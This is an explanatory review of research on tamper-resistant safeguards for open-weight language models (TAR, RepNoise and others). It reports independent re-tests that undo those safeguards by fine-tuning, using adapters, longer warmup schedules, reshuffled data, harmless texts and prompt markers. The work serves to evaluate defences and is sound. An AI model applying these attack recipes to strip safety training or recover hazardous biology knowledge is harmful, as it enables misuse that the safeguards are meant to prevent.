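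The set of attackers was also small, with six for biology. These combined three choices of text with two learning rates, 0.00002 and 0.00004. All six trained every weight using AdamW for 64 steps, with batches of 64 texts and no warmup. Two trained on the Pile passages and two on the Camel AI passages. The other two started on harmless texts and switched to biology at a random point, on average about two-thirds of the way through.

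The developers gave the simulated attackers 80% of the texts to be forgotten and measured L_TR on the other 20%, so a defence that only spoiled learning on the attackers' own passages would score badly.

### The gradient TAR leaves out

To improve the starting weights, the developers need to know how a small change to them would alter the result of the attack. For an attack of one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η and loss L, the chain rule gives

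∇_θ L_TR(θ′) = (I − η ∇²L(θ)) · g′, where θ′ = θ − η ∇L(θ)

g′ is the gradient of the tamper-resistance loss at the attacked weights θ′, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves g′ unchanged. ∇²L(θ) is the matrix of second derivatives of the attacker's loss. It describes how the attacker's gradient would change if the starting weights moved. For eight billion weights this matrix is far too large to write down, and a 64-step attack involves a product of 64 such factors.

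TAR drops the matrix and uses g′ alone. Tamirisa and colleagues write the attacked parameters as θ plus a perturbation, and treat the perturbation as a constant when they compute gradients. This is a straight-through estimator, similar to the BPDA method of Athalye and colleagues, and meta-learning researchers call the result a first-order method. In practice, the developers compute the update that would make the attacked model worse at biology and apply it to the pre-attack model.

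The shortcut does not rule out masking. It leaves out the matrix containing the information a defender would need to deliberately bend the attacker's path, but training can produce misleading gradients without aiming for them. One version of TAR that used the shortcut produced something that looks very much like masking.

Even with the shortcut, training takes a lot of computation. One simulated 64-step attack per round comes to 48,000 attacker steps over 750 rounds, 96 times as many as in a 500-step attack on the finished model. The developers save some computation by treating each point along a single 64-step run as a separate, shorter attack, although these attacks are not independent. They used eight 80-gigabyte Nvidia A100 processors, and they list the computation needed to scale to larger models as one of the method's limitations.

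### Two tamper-resistance losses

The obvious choice for L_TR, and the one MLAC uses, is the attacker's own loss with its sign reversed, so that the defender tries to raise the cross-entropy the attacker tries to lower. Tamirisa and colleagues found two problems with it. First, cross-entropy is −ln p for a next word to which the model gave probability p, so it has no upper limit, and a defender who keeps raising it can make training diverge. Second, the loss curves of the simulated attacks showed that the model learned to make the attacker's loss explode in the first few steps, while the loss at later steps stayed low.

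They then tried entropy instead. The entropy of a prediction, −Σ p ln p over all possible next words, measures how evenly the model spreads its probability, whichever word is correct. It is highest when every entry in the vocabulary is equally likely. Llama-3's vocabulary has 128,256 entries, so the maximum is ln 128,256, or about 11.76. The cross-entropy is then also about 11.76 for every word, because all words have the same probability. When L_TR rewarded high entropy at the attacked weights, the simulated attacker's loss eventually stayed high throughout the 64-step run. Tamirisa and colleagues describe the aim as flattening the attacker's loss at a high value, since the attacker can bring the loss back down if only its starting point is raised.

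In their published comparison, the developers capped the cross-entropy loss, so training did not reward pushing the loss above the cap. The loss still exploded in the early steps, so cross-entropy's lack of an upper limit does not explain the explosion. The cause may be that cross-entropy rewards confident wrong answers, which a few steps of fine-tuning correct quickly. This is a guess, and testing it would take an experiment that varies only the confidence of the wrong answers.

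### Does the entropy loss rule out masking?

With the cross-entropy loss, TAR obstructed fine-tuning only close to the released weights and left the underlying knowledge nearly intact. Attacks went badly in their first steps but recovered over the next few dozen. The defence would have looked strong in a five-step test, but the developers ran all 64 steps and saw it fail. This shows that training against simulated attackers can unintentionally produce a thin barrier, which is then only as wide as the attacks used to check for it.

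The entropy loss removes that weakness for attackers like the simulated ones, and its effect seems to last through attacks longer than those used in training. In the preprint, the developers fine-tuned the finished biology model for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00002. The attacker's loss never fell below 7, and it did not fall at all after step 200. Under the same attack, a model safeguarded with LLMU, an unlearning method without simulated attacks, took fewer than 20 steps to reach the loss range where knowledge usually comes back.

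But vanishing gradients also produce a loss that stays flat at a high value, because they give the optimizer little information about which way to move the weights. AdamW rescales each weight's gradient, so small gradients alone would not stop it, but small and noisy ones could make it move the weights in no consistent direction. The curve therefore fits either a model that has lost its biology knowledge or one that still has it but for which this optimizer cannot find a useful update direction.

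The height of the plateau favours the second explanation. A cross-entropy of 7 means that the model gives the correct next word a typical probability of about 1 in 1,100. A model that had never studied biology would do far better on a biology text, because most of the words and the grammar are ordinary English. After 1,000 training steps on such texts, the TAR model was still predicting even the ordinary English poorly. A gap in its knowledge of biology could not cause this alone, which points to a general obstacle to learning from these passages.

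The developers also trained versions of TAR against simulated inner-loop attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, then fine-tuned each version for 1,000 steps on held-out biology texts. The attacker's loss stayed on a plateau and then dropped, and longer simulated attacks tended to make the plateau higher and longer. The developers take this as a sign that robustness improves with the length of the simulated attack, and it does. The pattern also suggests that training puts an obstacle of finite width in the attacker's path, which longer simulated attacks extend, rather than removing the knowledge. Removal should not depend so directly on the number of simulated steps.

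One experiment showed that TAR models can still learn something from fine-tuning, which is evidence against a general obstacle to training. The developers fine-tuned the biology model on economics texts for 800 steps, and its accuracy on two MMLU economics subjects rose from 56.7% to 64.2% while its WMDP-Bio score stayed at 24.0%. A cybersecurity version gained 5.4 points in economics and 1.2 in cybersecurity, the suppressed subject. However, the learning rate was 0.000002, a tenth of the lower rate the simulated biology attackers used, so the experiment does not show whether the model could learn economics at the rates where it resisted biology. Some of the gain may also have been recovery of lost ability, since TAR had lowered the model's general scores by about 12 points.

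### Results on hazardous knowledge

The main test in the published version used 26 fine-tuning attacks on each biology model, with several random seeds, and averaged the results. General ability here means accuracy on the MMLU subjects unrelated to biology, measured before any attack. All figures are percentages, and random guessing scores 25.

| Safeguard | General ability | WMDP-Bio before attack | WMDP-Bio after attack |
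|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Max Entropy | 65.0 | 33.2 | 65.8 |
| LLMU | 65.5 | 29.9 | 61.3 |
| RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| MLAC, adapted | 49.1 | 31.2 | 50.6 |
| SOPHON, adapted | 27.2 | 24.0 | 28.3 |
| TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

The Max Entropy row serves as a control because that method also trains the model towards high entropy on biology texts, but without simulated attacks. Fine-tuning undid nearly all of that training's effect. TAR's advantage therefore comes from measuring entropy after an attack, not from the entropy loss itself.

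The adapted MLAC is the developers' extension of Henderson and colleagues' method to chat models. It reverses the sign of the attacker's cross-entropy loss and caps it at 11.76, because training diverged without a cap. The resulting model lost more general ability than the TAR model and resisted tampering less. SOPHON, which other researchers designed to stop small image models from learning particular kinds of data, produced a model that scored close to chance on everything. Developers rarely tune a rival method as thoroughly as their own, so these two rows are weaker evidence than the others, although Tamirisa and colleagues report heavy tuning for SOPHON.

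On average, attacks recovered about 7 of the 42 points that TAR had suppressed, compared with 34 of 39 for RMU. Despite TAR's low average, two attacks on it succeeded in the preprint.

TAR lowered general ability by 12.6 points, from 67.3% to 54.7%, while RMU and LLMU lowered it by about two points. The model lost 30% of its score above the guessing level on subjects that TAR was supposed to leave alone. The developers call the trade-off modest and compare it to the accuracy that image classifiers lose when they are made robust. In the preprint, lowering λ_TR, the weight that controls the trade-off, from 4.0 to 1.0 raised general ability to 62.5%, but also raised the average biology score after attack from 31.3% to 40.8%.

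Results for chemistry and cybersecurity look better, partly because there was less knowledge to suppress. Without any safeguard, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores only 47.8% on the chemistry questions and 46.4% on the cybersecurity ones. After the attacks, the TAR models scored 27.1% and 28.6%, with general ability at 56.5% and 60.7%. The chemistry score had been 28.4% before the attacks, so fine-tuning on hazardous chemistry seems to have taught that model nothing the test could detect.

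### Refusals

The developers also applied TAR to refusal of harmful requests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct already refuses most of them, so they kept its refusal training as the initial safeguard. The simulated attackers trained for 64 steps on conversations from a public Anthropic dataset in which human raters had rejected the assistant's reply. For L_TR the developers used the direct preference optimization (DPO) loss, which is low when the model gives a refusal a higher probability than a harmful reply to the same request. They ran 100 outer steps instead of 750, then trained the model for another 100 steps on ordinary conversations to restore some of its helpfulness.

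By the end of training, the simulated attacks had almost no effect on the model's preference for refusals, which stayed close to the maximum throughout each 64-step run. TAR did much worse in testing. After five fine-tuning attacks on a different set of harmful conversations, the TAR model complied with 63.9% of harmful requests on average, compared with 72.5% for the model with ordinary refusal training. The text of the preprint gives 61.7% for TAR, so the figure is uncertain by a couple of points, but the model complied with most harmful requests either way.

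TAR also roughly doubled the model's rate of harmful answers before any tampering, from 14.7% to 31.4%. The developers say this was not a priority and suggest combining TAR with a stronger starting safeguard. The model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded out of 10 by another language model, fell from 8.1 to 6.3. A developer using TAR would give up a good deal of quality, and some safety against ordinary users, to lower the rate of harmful answers after tampering by about nine percentage points.

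TAR defeated every simulated attacker in training, but that success did not carry over to test attackers that used other data and more steps. Similarly, thermometer encoding kept its accuracy only under the attack its developers had trained against.

### Attacks that got through

Tamirisa and colleagues state in the preprint that TAR is not robust to parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Both of their adapter attacks on the biology model used the same passages, optimizer and learning rates as attacks that TAR withstood, and differed only in training adapters instead of all the weights. All six attackers simulated during TAR's training had trained all the weights, so that training included no adapter attacks.

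This failure is stronger evidence of masking than the developers' own discussion suggests. Full fine-tuning can produce any model that an adapter can, because an attacker can add the adapter's matrices into the original weights. So when an adapter attack succeeds and full fine-tuning fails, weights that restore the knowledge exist within reach of full fine-tuning, but the optimizer did not find them. Athalye and colleagues treated the same kind of reversal in image attacks as a warning sign. At least for the attacks in that test, TAR's resistance to full fine-tuning overstated how much effort the best attacker would need.

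It is less clear why the adapters succeeded. One of a standard adapter's two matrices starts at zero, so the adapter contributes nothing at first and its early steps change the model gently. If TAR's defense depends on the attacker taking large steps near the released weights, a gentle start would get past it, and so would warmup or a lower learning rate. The developers did include some attacks with 30 steps of warmup.

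TAR's developers also name learning rates unlike those in training as a weakness, but this is hard to judge from their tests because most of the attacks closely resembled those used in training. The preprint reports 28 attacks on the biology model, a large number for a paper of this kind. Of these, 26 used one of the two learning rates that the simulated attackers had used, 22 used AdamW and 20 used the same set of biology passages. The six attacks with other optimizers kept the learning rates that suit AdamW. That probably made the two SGD attacks very weak, because SGD's steps shrink with the gradient, and at a learning rate of 0.00002 they would barely move the weights of any model. Qi and colleagues later re-tested TAR with other seeds, warmup schedules and adapters.

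### Patching a known hole

An earlier version of TAR failed against an attack that mixes harmless and hazardous texts. Fine-tuning on harmless texts first may move the model away from the region where TAR made hazardous knowledge hard to relearn, and biology texts can then restore that knowledge. The developers responded by adding a 64-step version of this attack to the training set, which accounts for the two mixed attackers among the six.

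| Training set of attackers | Average after all 28 attacks | After the mixed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Without the mixed attack | 50.2% | 63.9% |
| With the mixed attack | 31.3% | 24.7% |

The patch brought the biology score after the 1,000-step mixed attack down to chance, although training had included only 64 steps of that attack. It also lowered the average score across all the attacks by 19 points, so its benefit was not limited to one attack. On this basis, Tamirisa and colleagues expect that future work could easily fix the adapter weakness in the same way.

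They may be right about adapters, but the same result shows how much TAR's resistance depends on which attacks its developers anticipated. Without the mixed attack in the training set, nearly half of the tampering resistance they reported was missing, and testing against the original set of attacks would not have revealed this. The developers can fix only the weaknesses they find before release, since later fixes don't reach copies already published. Tamirisa and colleagues accept that determined attackers can eventually get around tamper-resistance, and they describe it as a supplement to other protections.

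### From thousands of steps to hundreds

The claims about TAR became more modest between the preprint and the conference paper. The preprint's abstract describes safeguards that adversaries cannot remove "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning" and concludes that tamper-resistance is a tractable problem. The conference paper's abstract describes resistance to hundreds of steps and concludes that progress on tamper-resistance is possible.

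| | Preprint | Conference paper |
|---|---|---|
| Attack length in the threat model | 1,000 to 5,000 steps | 500 steps |
| Attacks on the biology model | 28 | 26 |
| WMDP-Bio after attack, TAR | 31.3% | 35.2% |
| WMDP-Bio after attack, Max Entropy | 60.1% | 65.8% |
| WMDP-Bio after attack, Min Posterior | 57.2% | 66.0% |

The preprint had two attacks of 5,000 steps, and these are probably the two that disappeared. The baselines suggest that the later test was harder, even though its longest attack was a tenth as long. Max Entropy and Min Posterior, which trains a model to give the correct next word a low probability, had exactly the same scores before attack in both versions, so the models were probably the same. Both scored higher after the conference paper's shorter attacks than after the preprint's longer ones, by about 6 and 9 points. The revised attacks must therefore have been stronger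 in some respect other than length, perhaps in their settings. This means that the claim of "thousands of steps" applied only to particular attack recipes from the start.

The biology model also changed between the two versions. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) released the first models on 7 August 2024 in *tamper-resistance*, the project's code repository. On 14 October they announced a replacement, TAR-Bio-v2, because they had found contamination in the instruction-following part of their retain data, and they asked researchers to use the new model for evaluations. The retain loss rewards a model for predicting the retain texts well, so with biology among those texts, training had been suppressing the subject in passages from the Pile while preserving it in conversations. That probably explains why the first model did so much better on biology questions in chat format, so this weakness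 may be little evidence of a flaw in the method itself.

The preprint's lower score after attack, 31.3%, probably comes from the first model. Anyone comparing results on TAR needs to know which of the two models each tester used. Attacking the second is the fairer test of the method.

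## Independent re-runs: random seeds, warmup schedules and adapters

Qi and colleagues, from Princeton and Google, attacked both released TAR biology models, mainly the second, as well as a model built with another method, representation noising (RepNoise). They picked these two defences because the developers of each had stated which attackers they were defending against and where the defence failed. The re-tests stayed within those limits, using only fine-tuning and mostly the learning rates that the developers had tested. Any successful attack therefore contradicted something the developers had claimed.

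### How RepNoise works

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, tried to remove a model's ability to write harmful answers without simulating any attacks. They started from evidence that safety training leaves harmful capabilities in place and merely routes around them. Their method therefore changes the activations that the model produces while reading harmful text. Training minimises

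L = ℓ_stability + α · ℓ_noise − β · ℓ_ascent

ℓ_stability is the next-word loss on harmless text, which protects ordinary ability. ℓ_noise measures how far the activations on harmful text are from random Gaussian noise, so lowering it scrambles them. ℓ_ascent is the next-word loss on harmful answers, and the minus sign means that training pushes it up. The developers apply the last two terms at every layer. Their reasoning is that later layers can't recover information that earlier activations no longer carry, so an attacker would have to teach the model the harmful material again.

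RepNoise's developers trained Llama-2-7B-chat, an older Meta model, for one pass over 10,000 harmful questions, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. The questions came from BeaverTails, a public dataset of answers that people had labelled safe or unsafe. The developers then attacked the model by fine-tuning it on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful pairs, at learning rates of 0.00003, 0.00006 and 0.00008. A classifier scored the answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The undefended model's score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, depending on the attack, while the RepNoise model's score stayed between 0.08 and 0.13. RepNoise lowered the MMLU score by only about a point, far less than TAR did.

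Rosati and colleagues reported several failures themselves. A learning rate of 0.0003 with 10,000 pairs raised the score to 0.74, and so did an attack using 100 harmful questions from a different dataset, HEx-PHI. The results also depended heavily on the random seed. With one seed the defence survived three passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.00008, and with another it failed after one pass. Because of this sensitivity, they left averages over seeds out of the main paper, so its main results show the defence holding against every attack.

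### The same texts in a different order

In the original RepNoise tests, the attack code fed the model its texts in a fixed order, and the model always chose the most probable next word, so each experiment had only one possible outcome. Qi and colleagues reproduced the published figures with this setup. They then shuffled the texts and ran each attack five times with different seeds. At the two higher learning rates, the most harmful of the five runs scored almost the same as the undefended Llama-2 model after the same attack.

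TAR's attack code was written to shuffle the texts, but a software library it relied on apparently put them back in a fixed order and overrode the seed. Qi and colleagues avoided this by shuffling the texts beforehand. They ran six attacks on the second TAR model, four from the preprint and two of their own. All six used AdamW for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00002. The attacks in the first five rows below used the biology passages that TAR had trained the model to forget.

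| Attack | Weights trained | Operations (×10¹⁷) | WMDP-Bio in the preprint | WMDP-Bio in the re-tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, batches of 32 | All | 4.4 | No recovery | Over 60% in the best of five runs |
| Constant rate, batches of 64 | All | 8.9 | About 45% | Over 60% in the best of five runs |
| 30 warmup steps, then constant rate | All | 8.8 | No recovery | Over 60% in the best of five runs |
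| Constant rate, batches of 64 | Adapter | 7.1 | Mostly recovered | Mostly recovered |
| 100 warmup steps, then cosine decline | All | 8.8 | Not tested | Mostly recovered in every run |
| 100 warmup steps, then cosine decline, on harmless biology | All | 25 | Not tested | Mostly recovered |

The model scored about 25% before the attacks, compared with about 71% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct without any safeguard. The preprint's figures probably come from the first TAR model, so the two right-hand columns may describe different weights. If so, the difference should have favoured the defence, because the developers released the second model to suppress biology knowledge more thoroughly.

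Shuffling the fine-tuning texts adds no information or computation. If one order fails and another restores most of the score, both runs could have reached weights that restore it, but only one did. Fine-tuning results may vary this much on any model, though. Qi and colleagues checked this for RepNoise by running the same attacks on the undefended model, but they ran no such control for TAR.

An attacker can exploit this variation by repeating the attack. If one run in five succeeds, the attacker needs five runs on average, and ten runs give an 89% chance of at least one success. Qi and colleagues recommend reporting the worst result over several seeds, because a defender can't control which seeds an attacker uses.

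### A different trainer

Qi and colleagues also rewrote the attacks using Hugging Face's SFT Trainer, a standard fine-tuning program. With the same data and settings, the new code made the RepNoise model as harmful as the undefended one, and did so more consistently than the original code.

The original code contained an error that probably weakened the attack. It computed the loss on every token, including the question and the padding (blank tokens that bring short texts up to a common length), so some of the training went into predicting blanks. The new code computed the loss only on the answers. It also sampled words at random when generating answers, while the original always took the most probable word, so the trainer was not quite the only difference.

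Qi and colleagues also found that 75.3% of the test set appeared in the data used for both the defence and the attack, although Rosati and colleagues wrote that they always evaluated attacked models on unseen samples. This overlap could have biased the result in either direction, because both the attacker and the defender had trained on test questions. Qi and colleagues built separate sets of 4,986 attack examples and 699 test questions, and again found no significant difference between the defended and undefended models.

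A bug in the attack is a simpler explanation for its failure than gradient masking, but only a partial one, because the same buggy attack raised the undefended model's score to 0.74. RepNoise did make the model more resistant, but only to a weak attack.

The Hugging Face trainer also made the attacks on TAR more stable and more successful. Qi and colleagues don't isolate the cause. One possible cause is gradient clipping, which this trainer applies by default and which shortens any very long gradient before the optimizer uses it. Clipping would matter if TAR's protection came from a few very large gradients, and their measurements suggest that it does.

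### A longer warmup

The two most informative attacks on TAR used the same texts, batch size, peak learning rate and number of steps, but different learning rate schedules. One raised the learning rate over 30 warmup steps and then held it constant. Its results varied widely, and it sometimes failed. The other raised the rate over 100 warmup steps and then lowered it along a cosine curve, and it restored most of the WMDP-Bio score every time.

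Qi and colleagues plotted the attacker's loss to find out why. With no warmup or 30 warmup steps, the loss shot up within the first few steps and the gradients were extremely large. With 100 warmup steps, the spike mostly disappeared and the loss fell smoothly to near zero. The loss is weak evidence of recovered knowledge, because the attack went through its 6,046 passages about eleven times and the model could have memorised them. The WMDP-Bio score is better evidence, since its questions weren't in those passages.

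They suspect that the large gradients caused large changes to the weights, which broke the model. This explanation needs some refinement, because with AdamW a larger gradient does not by itself produce a larger step. Warmup shortens the steps at the start. Over the first 30 steps, a 30-step warmup lets each weight move about half as far as a constant learning rate does, and a 100-step warmup about 15% as far. Every run computes its first gradient at the released weights, so warmup can't change that gradient, only where the weights go next. The spike therefore probably arises because the first few full-length steps move the weights into a region of very high loss, which a gentler start avoids.

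AdamW may also make it hard to leave that region. It scales each weight's steps by a running average of past squared gradients, which covers about a thousand steps at the usual settings. If a weight's gradient in the first step were a thousand times larger than its later ones, AdamW would still be shortening that weight's steps about fortyfold at step 500. This would help to explain the curve that TAR's developers published, in which the attacker's loss stayed above 7 for 1,000 steps. It would also explain why clipping helps. None of these papers tested the idea, but resetting the running average after the spike would do so.

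Qi and colleagues changed the warmup and the later learning-rate decay together, so they can't strictly separate the two effects. But the spike occurs at the start, long before the cosine decay would matter, so the longer warmup is the more likely cause of the attack's success. This suggests that much of TAR's resistance to full fine-tuning comes from an obstacle close to the released weights. That is gradient masking in the broad sense, because the usual recipe fails and a slightly gentler one succeeds with the same number of operations.

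RepNoise needs a different explanation, because its developers' attacks already used warmup for the first tenth of the steps, followed by cosine decay, and the model still resisted some runs. Qi and colleagues published no loss curves for RepNoise, and it isn't clear which part of training the seed affects.

### Adapters and an MIT thesis

TAR's developers had already reported that adapter attacks restore the suppressed knowledge, and Qi and colleagues confirmed this with both the original code and their own. Qi and colleagues object that only two of the TAR preprint's 28 attacks used adapters, so the most effective method had little effect on the average. They argue that if attackers can use adapters, the developers should treat the result as a security failure.

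In an MIT master's thesis, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Zhang (2025) attacked TAR by training all the weights and by parameter-efficient fine-tuning. TAR improved resistance compared with models that had no safeguard, but the same attack succeeded under some initializations and failed under others. Someone repeating these tests could therefore get a more favourable impression of TAR, depending on the seed. With adapters, the seed sets the starting values of one of the two added matrices as well as the order of the texts. With full fine-tuning, the model always starts from the released weights, so "initialization" there presumably means the seed.

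Zhang calls the inconsistency a critical security risk because a single success is enough for misuse. This is compatible with her finding that TAR helps. An attack that used to work every time and now works only some of the time is harder to carry out, but only by a few repeat runs.

### Recovery from harmless text

Seeds, trainers and warmup all affect how well the attacker's optimizer works. Changing the training texts can show whether the knowledge was still in the model. Qi and colleagues argue that if a model has lost some information, training it on texts that don't contain that information should not bring it back.

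For TAR, they fine-tuned the second model on 42,426 biology passages that its developers had chosen as harmless and used during training to preserve ordinary ability. With the 100-step warmup, this restored most of the WMDP-Bio score, both with the original code and their own.

The TAR model probably never lost its knowledge of hazardous biology, since it is unlikely to have learned most of it from these passages. The passages are still about biology, and a language model sorted them, so a few relevant facts might have slipped in. But the attack went through them only about one and a half times, and O'Brien and colleagues' models, which had never seen hazardous biology, stayed weak on it after ten times as many steps on that subject.

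The second TAR model was meant to suppress only biology, but after fine-tuning with certain settings and seeds it also regained its scores on the chemistry and cybersecurity questions. Since biology passages can't teach cybersecurity, TAR must have damaged the model's general ability to use what it knew, and fine-tuning on almost any coherent text probably repaired some of that damage.

Qi and colleagues tested RepNoise with two fine-tuning attacks, each using 100 harmless examples. One set trained the model to adopt the persona of an absolutely obedient assistant, and the other contained ordinary instructions chosen because training on them tends to weaken refusals. Each attack went through its examples 25 times in batches of 64, or about 50 steps. Both largely restored the model's tendency to answer harmful questions.

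This result counts against the claim that RepNoise removes the information needed to answer. It doesn't show that RepNoise made anything worse, because harmless data can also undo refusals in ordinary chat models. Rosati and colleagues had run similar tests on a RepNoise model with other settings and concluded that it withstood them. But on their scale from 1 (harmless) to 5, obedience training raised the defended model's score from 1.03 to 3.4 and the undefended model's from 1.02 to 4.2. Training on ordinary instructions raised the defended model's score to 2.13 and the undefended model's to 1.68.

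The RepNoise paper gives another reason to doubt that the information had gone. Its developers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether a text is harmful. With β set to 4, the probes did clearly worse on the RepNoise model than on the original. With β at 0.001, which gave better resistance and is the setting in the released model that Qi and colleagues attacked, average probe accuracy fell by only 0.003. Probes can rely on incidental features of the text, and a model may recognise harmful text without being able to write it. But the version that resisted attacks better had lost almost none of the information the probes could detect, so its resistance probably didn't come from removing that information.

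### Changing the prompt

A new prompt can reveal retained knowledge without any training. The first TAR model scored above 45% on WMDP-Bio when it gave free-form replies in chat format. Qi and colleagues also ran the standard letter-ranking test on this benchmark, with and without the chat format, and with and without a special marker at the start of the text.

| Model | Plain question | With opening marker | With chat format | With both |
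|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 71.1 | 73.2 | 56.5 | 50.2 |
| First TAR model | 24.0 | 39.8 | 30.0 | 35.4 |
| Second TAR model | 28.1 | 24.3 | 25.1 | 25.1 |

Adding one marker raised the first TAR model's score by almost 16 points. The undefended model gained only two, so the marker didn't simply make the test easier. The chat format lowered the undefended model's score, probably because a chat model tends to start its reply with a sentence rather than a letter.

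The second TAR model stays near chance in all four formats, but it recovered after training on harmless passages. Stable scores across prompts are therefore not enough to show successful unlearning, because they rule out only one kind of hidden knowledge.

The second TAR model is also more badly damaged than the first in some respects. Qi and colleagues asked the models 100 basic biology questions unrelated to weapons and measured the perplexity of the replies, which is higher when GPT-2, another language model, assigns the text a lower probability. The average was 3.8 for the original model, 5.0 for the first TAR model and 16.4 for the second. With the opening marker and no chat format, the second model's perplexity reached 91.6. It solved 21.1% of a set of programming problems, compared with 54.7% for the original, and none with the marker. It also complied with 32.2% of the requests in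 a benchmark of harmful instructions, fewer than the first TAR model but more than the original.

### What the developers can say in reply

TAR's developers replaced the first model, narrowed their claim and used several random seeds in the published tests. The two groups thank each other for discussions or feedback in their acknowledgements, so the exchange seems to have been cooperative. For adapters, TAR's developers propose adding the attack to the simulated attackers. This might also work for longer warmups, but these re-tests can't show that it would.

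They could also object that the new attacks ran for 1,000 steps, twice the length in their published threat model. This is a fair point about the final version's claim, but not about the preprint's. Qi and colleagues report WMDP-Bio scores only at the end of each run, so their results don't show whether the attack with the longer warmup would have worked within 500 steps.

Qi and colleagues concede that these defences may still make attacks harder in some cases, and that future versions may do better. They add that a defence can make attacks harder on average without improving the worst case at all. Some constant-rate attacks on TAR did fail, so an attacker who ran one standard recipe once might well give up. Such a safeguard could also help protect against people who remove protections by accident, though RepNoise would be a poor choice for this, since 100 harmless examples were enough to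 undo it.

How much extra computation TAR requires of an attacker remains unknown, because Qi and colleagues compare the attacked TAR model with Llama-3 before any safeguard, not with a model that has been through Random Mapping alone and then the same attack. About 9 × 10¹⁷ operations restored most of the score, which puts an upper limit on TAR's resistance. If the Random Mapping model recovered just as fully after a tenth of that work, TAR might have increased the computation needed by as much as ten times, or by much less if a better attack exists. All six attacks on TAR also used the same learning rate, which its simulated attackers had used in training.

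## Sweeps over learning rates and optimizers

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* tests the same attack at five learning rates on ten earlier defences and an undefended Llama model, counting the steps each model took to reach 60% on WMDP-Bio. Domenic Rosati led both this project and the earlier work on RepNoise, one of the ten defences. The project also introduced a new defence, SpecDef, which gave the team some reason to look hard for failures in the older ones.

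### One attack at five learning rates

The attack trains all the weights on questions from WMDP-Bio itself. The team set aside 255 questions for testing and fine-tuned each model on the other 1,020, in batches of six, for up to three passes (510 steps). The attack uses AdamW, warmup over the first tenth of the steps, gradient clipping, and a different shuffle of the questions for each of three random seeds. A run stops early if the model scores above 60% on the test questions, or if its perplexity on Wikipedia text doubles, which the team counts as a broken model and a successful defence. They chose the range of learning rates by trial. Below 0.000001 no run reached 60% within 510 steps, and above 0.00003 training diverged.

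The table below covers eight of the ten defences. Several are plain unlearning methods with no special protection against fine-tuning, including GradDiff, NPO, ELM and RMU. GradDiff raises the model's loss on the texts to forget while keeping it low on the texts to retain, and NPO is a gentler version of the same idea. NPO-SAM is NPO with an addition meant to resist relearning. RR scrambles the activations that carry hazardous knowledge. The RepNoise model here was trained to suppress biology and is not the chat model that Qi and colleagues attacked. The table omits SimNPO, a variant of NPO that behaved much like it, and a model trained on filtered data.

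Each cell gives the average number of steps to reach 60% over three seeds. "No" means that no run reached 60% in 510 steps, and the percentage is the average final score.

| Model | Score before attack | 0.000001 | 0.000005 | 0.000008 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 33 | 30 | 23 | 20 |
| RR | 25.1% | 300 | 33 | 30 | 23 | 23 |
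| RMU | 25.9% | No (55.8%) | 40 | 33 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | No (46.8%) | 40 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| NPO | 28.2% | No (50.6%) | 66 | 46 | 40 | 46 |
| NPO-SAM | 27.5% | No (45.6%) | 73 | 46 | 43 | 63 |
| TAR | 29.0% | No (30.7%) | 126 | 76 | 66 | 66 |
| GradDiff | 22.7% | No (44.4%) | 223 | 90 | 70 | 50 |

TAR looks effective if tested only at the lowest learning rate, but it fails at higher rates. At the lowest rate, the TAR model had gained less than two points after 510 steps, while every other model that missed the target had gained at least 14. At five times that rate, the TAR model passed 60% after about 126 steps, and at ten times, after about 66. Both were within the attack's first pass through its 1,020 questions, which takes 170 steps.

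The step cap may account for part of the failure at the lowest rate. With AdamW, 510 steps at 0.000001 can move a weight about as far as 102 steps at 0.000005, and the TAR model needed 126 steps at 0.000005. The slow runs may therefore have ended shortly before the score would have started to climb. The cap can't be the whole explanation, because by the same calculation RMU's slow runs went more than twice as far as they needed to and still ended below 60%. The team also found that many language models hardly learn at all below 0.000001, so that rate is at the edge of the range where fine-tuning works.

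### Which TAR model, and what 60% means

According to the table's caption, every method used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This is probably wrong for the TAR row, because TAR's developers built their models on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. According to an appendix, the base was Llama-3 or Llama-3.1 depending on the defence, and the team used models that other researchers had already trained and put on Hugging Face, mostly from two collections. The TAR row may therefore describe another group's version of TAR rather than the second model that TAR's developers asked people to test. That makes it better evidence about TAR as a method than about either official release.

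The 60% target is also higher than it looks. The undefended model scored only 48.2% on these test questions before any training, although Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores about 71% on the full benchmark in other researchers' tests. So even a model with no lost knowledge to recover had to gain about 12 points. Some of that gain must come from learning how to answer this kind of question, perhaps by using cues such as answer length. The step count therefore doesn't show whether a model that reaches 60% has regained most of its biology knowledge, or has regained only some of it and learned how to answer the questions.

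With 255 questions, a score near 60% has a standard error of about three points. A run stops the first time it passes 60%, so a score that is high by chance can end it early. The step counts also look like averages of multiples of ten, so the undefended model's count of 10 steps at the highest learning rate probably means it had passed 60% by the first check.

### How much TAR slows the attack

TAR's step count was 3.2 times RMU's at a learning rate of 0.000005, 2.3 times at 0.000008, 2.2 times at 0.00001 and 2.9 times at 0.00003. Relative to the undefended model, the ratios at the same learning rates are 4.2, 3.8, 3.3 and 6.6, but these overstate TAR's advantage because the undefended model started 19 points higher and had less to gain. The comparison with RMU doesn't have that problem, since TAR started about three points above RMU, which would have slightly helped the attacker of TAR.

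A slowdown of two to three times over RMU therefore seems real, and it could be an underestimate. Every RMU run at the four higher rates finished within 40 steps, while the learning rate was still rising during the 51-step warmup. A shorter warmup might have broken RMU sooner, whereas the TAR model seems to need a gradual one. The team used the same recipe for every model, as a fair comparison of defences requires, but an attacker would tune it to each model.

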